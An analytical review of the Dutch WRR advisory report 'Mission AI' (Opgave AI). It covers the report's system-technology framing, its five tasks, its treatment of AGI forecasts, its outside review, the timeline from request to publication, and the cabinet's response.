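### Why there is no list of values

The cabinet had asked about AI's impact on public values. Prins and colleagues decided to ask what kind of technology AI is, rather than write another list of values with the threats to each, which would have been the obvious answer. They mention a count of more than three hundred existing sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, many of which centre on explainability, transparency, non-discrimination, privacy, autonomy and liability.

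The council was free to word the research question differently from the request, according to *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2022), its self-study for the independent committee that evaluates it every five years. It did this with another request around the same time. The cabinet had asked whether health care would remain affordable, and the council also examined whether there would be enough staff and public support.

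One of the authors' reasons was that any list would be provisional. AI had only begun to spread, and in each new field it affects the values that matter there, such as safety in traffic, health in hospitals and good decision-making in government. The cabinet itself had mentioned these values. Oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI* reports that thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries made the request. A list of the usual AI values would therefore have been too narrow for them.

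"Mission AI" also describes the effects as too unpredictable to list. Trains and cars changed the layout of cities because people no longer had to live near their work, and electrical appliances affected the position of women. People first expected the car to make cities cleaner by replacing horses, whose manure spread disease.

Technology can also change what a value means to people. The car made long journeys and a new youth culture possible, and so influenced ideas of privacy, freedom and autonomy. "Mission AI" therefore objects even to the word "impact", which suggests that AI strikes a static society from outside. This view makes it easy to overlook how AI could strengthen public values.

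These are good reasons not to treat a list as complete, but weaker reasons not to have one. An official deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know what to check, and the government can revise a list as it learns more. *Mission AI* partly accepts this. It calls the existing inventories very important, and its summary names eight things that AI will affect: safety, health, autonomy, freedom, civil rights, the rule of law, justice and inclusion. All eight reappear in the cabinet's response to the report, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), so ministers evidently found a list useful.

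### From the steam engine to five tasks

Freedomlab's working paper had used researchers' existing term "general purpose technology", but "Mission AI" uses "system technology" instead. "System" refers both to the set of technologies that AI consists of or depends on and to AI's effect on society as a whole. The report then examines how societies dealt with four earlier system technologies, from the steam engine to the computer, and derives five tasks from the patterns it finds.

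The first three patterns led to the tasks of demystification, contextualisation and engagement. Mission AI includes demystification because extreme hopes and fears arise around every system technology. Contextualisation is needed because such technologies never work alone. The combustion engine needed a steel industry, and AI needs data, chips and organisations that have adapted their work to it. Engagement is necessary because large companies and governments can afford to adopt a new technology early. Civil society usually gets involved later, although public protest has often made technology better and safer.

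A government can regulate a new technology fairly easily, but it does not yet know the technology's effects. By the time these are clear, powerful companies and earlier decisions are hard to change. The first cars had no seat belts or number plates, and their drivers had no traffic rules or driving tests. Lawmakers later had to deal with wider questions, such as how to weigh a road network against nature, or whether to put electricity cables above or below ground. The council likewise wants AI legislation to cover mass data collection and the power of technology companies. It also proposes a certificate for people who work with AI, which resembles a driving licence.

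Positioning comes from the talk of a global race that usually accompanies a new system technology. Some countries even try to develop the technology entirely within their own borders. The council advises the Netherlands to focus less on the race and more on its connections abroad, particularly within the EU.

The tasks drew on the group's many conversations in the field as well as on history. Prins told Oncologie.nu that the group had mostly heard two extremes in those conversations, which supports the case for demystification.

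"Mission AI" describes the five tasks as universal because they concern basic parts of any society, such as public debate, business, power and international relations. This breadth helps a government look beyond the latest incident, but it makes the scheme hard to test. Nuclear power and vaccines also need public understanding, suitable conditions, involvement, rules and international agreements, so AI's fit with all five tasks is weak evidence that it resembles electricity. The four earlier technologies all spread through the whole economy, so their history is useful for working out what a government must do if AI spreads as widely, but not for judging whether it will.

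*Opgave AI* explains in its introduction why it turns to history, but not how it selected and compared its cases. This is in line with WRR policy. An earlier evaluation committee had wanted a fuller account of methods, and the WRR says it has become much more explicit about them. But it decided against a separate methods passage in every report, because its reports are advice to government and parliament, not accounts of research. That is reasonable for most readers in The Hague, but *Opgave AI* should have been an exception because so much of its advice depends on comparing those cases.

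### Where the comparison is weakest

The past could be a poor guide to AI. Prins and colleagues reply that they also consider how AI differs from earlier system technologies, and that they do not assume history repeats itself or technology follows a fixed course. This is a fair defence, since an analogy can help researchers find good questions even if it does not predict the answers.

The comparison with the steam engine is less convincing on autonomy. "Mission AI" adopts a definition under which AI systems analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve goals. A steam engine does not do this, so its history offers little help with a system that pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend. The difference matters more as AI systems become more capable.

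The authors did not expect very capable systems soon. In a visual summary of the report, Prins and colleagues list eight myths about AI and digital technology, including that AI will soon equal humans and that it will turn malicious. In the report itself, they write that most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to take at least several decades if it comes at all. In a footnote, they cite a 2018 book by Martin Ford, who interviewed 23 experts and asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. The average answer was 2099.

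This was weak evidence for calling the idea a myth, even in 2021. With so few answers, a couple of very late dates can raise the average a lot, and the average doesn't show whether anyone expected AGI soon.

The treatment of AGI in "Mission AI" also fits badly with the rest of its argument. The report refuses to list the values at stake because nobody can foresee what a system technology will do, yet it counts the early arrival of AGI among the myths. This affected its advice that the government should be critical of people who describe risky AI scenarios as well as of those with high expectations. It would have been more consistent to present human-level AI as a possibility with a very uncertain date, and to ask what the government should do if it came early.

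### Six outside readers

In the last phase of the project, the group sent texts to six people outside the council:

- Luc Steels, emeritus professor of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel
- Marleen Stikker, director of Waag, an Amsterdam organisation concerned with technology and society
- Tom Demeyer, Waag's chief technology officer
- Stavros Zouridis, a member of the Dutch Safety Board
- José van Dijck, professor of media studies at Utrecht University
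- Koen Frenken, professor of innovation studies at Utrecht University

Steels was the only professor of AI among the six readers, although Demeyer also had a technical post. No historian of technology seems to have reviewed the historical comparison, and Frenken's field was the closest to it. Van Dijck had also spoken to the group during its research. People who have contributed to a text are less likely to notice what it lacks, but this is a minor problem when it applies to only one reader.

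According to the WRR's description of such reviews, the council discusses a list of possible reviewers, the project group makes a proposal, and the council's presidium decides. The group later summarises the comments for the council, explains how it has used them and gives reasons for any it has rejected. The council then adopts the final text, having discussed drafts in its fortnightly meetings, where members try to reach consensus. The council developed this procedure further between 2018 and 2022, so it may not have followed every step for the AI report.

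The presidium has four members, including the chair, Prins. She also led the AI project, so unless she stepped aside, she helped choose her own group's reviewers. This weakens the outside review as a safeguard against her double role. The discussion of names in the full council helps, because the other members could object or suggest someone more critical.

The report thanks the six readers but does not include their comments. It would be useful to know what Steels thought of the passages on AGI, for example. The council asks reviewers for confidentiality because early press attention can make it harder for politicians to accept a report. That justifies secrecy before publication, but the council could have published the comments with the group's replies afterwards.

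The self-study contains little about the quality of *Opgave AI*. The council illustrates its work with five other projects and mentions the AI report mainly as an example of advice that puts a new subject on the agenda.

### Forty-one months

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2018 | The cabinet submits its request |
| 2 October 2018 | The council holds the kick-off meeting |
| 8 October 2019 | The cabinet releases its AI action plan |
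| 21 April 2021 | The Dutch government receives the proposed EU regulation |
| 5 November 2021 | The council writes to the prime minister |
| 11 November 2021 | The council publishes the report |
| 8 December 2021 | The economic affairs minister sends it to the House of Representatives |
| 7 October 2022 | The cabinet responds |
| 25 January 2023 | A House committee debates the response |
| 31 January 2023 | The council announces the English edition |

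The report appeared 41 months after the request, longer than the one to three years the WRR says its projects take. The pandemic may have slowed the work. The council found that working from home made creative cooperation harder, though it thinks its work did not suffer too much overall. It held almost no in-person meetings or working visits in 2020 and 2021, so the group's visits to NATO and the French government probably took place before the pandemic.

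Dutch and European policy had changed a great deal in the meantime. The action plan and the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society organisations, both date from 2019. The Dutch government received the EU proposal on 21 April 2021, according to *Fiche*, by Kaag, then foreign minister. The council would have missed the proposal if it had finished within two years. *Mission AI*, published less than seven months after the proposal arrived, gives the proposal's requirement that every member state appoint an authority to supervise AI as one reason for building a new policy infrastructure.

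These changes make the WRR's "agenda-setting" label for the report questionable. The WRR says such advice suits subjects that are still largely free of policy, where it can look for supporters early. For subjects with many established interests and laws, it recommends listening to everyone involved and preparing for resistance. AI was close to the first kind of subject in 2018, but by late 2021 it was moving towards the second, and most ministries had their own AI policies to defend.

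The two editions differ on who received the report. The Dutch edition contains the letter to Prime Minister Rutte, while Sheikh and colleagues write in the English preface that the council presented the report to the minister of economic affairs and climate policy, then Stef Blok. Both are probably right. The letter formally asked the whole cabinet for its findings on the report, and Blok was an obvious person to accept the report because the request for it had come through his ministry.

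When Blok forwarded the report to the House, he left the response to the next cabinet, citing the report's size, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations. He thought a response might be possible before the summer of 2022. Leaving it to the next cabinet was defensible because his own was a caretaker cabinet, but it meant that the ministers who answered the advice were not the ones who had requested it.

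The timing may also have helped the council. The parties forming the new government published their coalition agreement in December 2021, about a month after the report. It was the first such agreement with a separate chapter on digitalisation, including AI, and the new cabinet had a state secretary for the subject. The cabinet does not credit the council with either the chapter or the post. The childcare benefits scandal, in which public bodies had used algorithms, had already given politicians a strong reason to act.

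### What the cabinet accepted

The response came eleven months after the letter to Rutte. *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2022), an internal memo, describes how the ministries agreed on it. Officials discussed a draft on 31 August. The education ministry asked for a passage on the definition of AI, the social affairs ministry wanted more emphasis on public knowledge, and the defence ministry asked for a clearer explanation of feedback between developers, users and the people affected. The House received the memo only on 18 October, when Adriaansens (2022), Blok's successor, explained that the ministry had left it out by mistake.

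The cabinet agreed that AI is a system technology. Because the council had approached AI so broadly, the cabinet's reply also covered general digital policy and even simple algorithms, which can also have serious consequences for citizens. The cabinet followed the council's advice on algorithm registers and went further by making registration compulsory for public bodies.

The cabinet did not accept the council's closing recommendation, an AI coordination centre backed by a ministerial subcommittee, as it stood. It had chosen not to create a new subcommittee when it took office, and according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the ministries could not agree on the form and staffing of an "AI unit". They would coordinate through their regular meetings instead. This disagreement rather supports the council's view that existing arrangements were inadequate. The cabinet was more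 ambitious on supervision, funding an algorithm supervisor for 2023 within the existing data protection authority, although the council had thought it too early for a dedicated AI regulator.

The House influenced the cabinet's response before it appeared. In April its digital affairs committee asked the minister to consider whether new rules would be workable (Tweede Kamer, *Verzoek inzake de kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'*, 2022). In its response, the cabinet promised to test whether the register, a framework for using algorithms and the supervisor's new duties were feasible.

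In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Van Weerdenburg of the PVV called the response a large evasive manoeuvre and an insult to the council. She complained that six ministers and state secretaries had needed a year to list plans, working groups and agendas. Her complaint was fair for many of the recommendations, but when the committee's chair raised the new supervisor, she acknowledged that it counted as real action. Rajkowski of the VVD agreed with the cabinet's direction but wanted some steps to go faster.

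On the day of the debate, a newspaper published an opinion article submitted by Rajkowski and a colleague and written entirely by ChatGPT. Fourteen months earlier, Prins and colleagues had predicted in their introduction that journalism would remain human work.

### The English edition

The WRR (2021) published an English summary in its newsletter in December 2021, and the book followed more than a year later. The WRR argued that the book would be useful abroad because its advice, drawn from comparisons with earlier technologies, does not depend on the issues of the day. This is plausible for the five tasks but less so for the recommendations, which still come under the heading of AI policy in the Netherlands.

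Sheikh and colleagues kept the structure of the Dutch report, but some headings became more forceful in the English translation. The Dutch heading for demystification means roughly "from image to understanding", while the English one is "From Fiction to Facts". That wording suits the belief that AI is always neutral, which they also count as a myth, but it suits forecasts of human-level AI less well because nobody could check those against facts in 2021.

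The preface to the English edition mentions neither the cabinet's request nor its response, which was almost four months old when the council announced the book. Foreign readers cannot learn from the preface that the cabinet had asked about public values or that it had declined to set up the proposed subcommittee. The preface names the same six reviewers as the Dutch report, so the adaptation does not seem to have been reviewed separately. Since Prins and Brom edited the series, an outside reader would have been useful, if only to suggest a short new foreword about ChatGPT and the cabinet's response.
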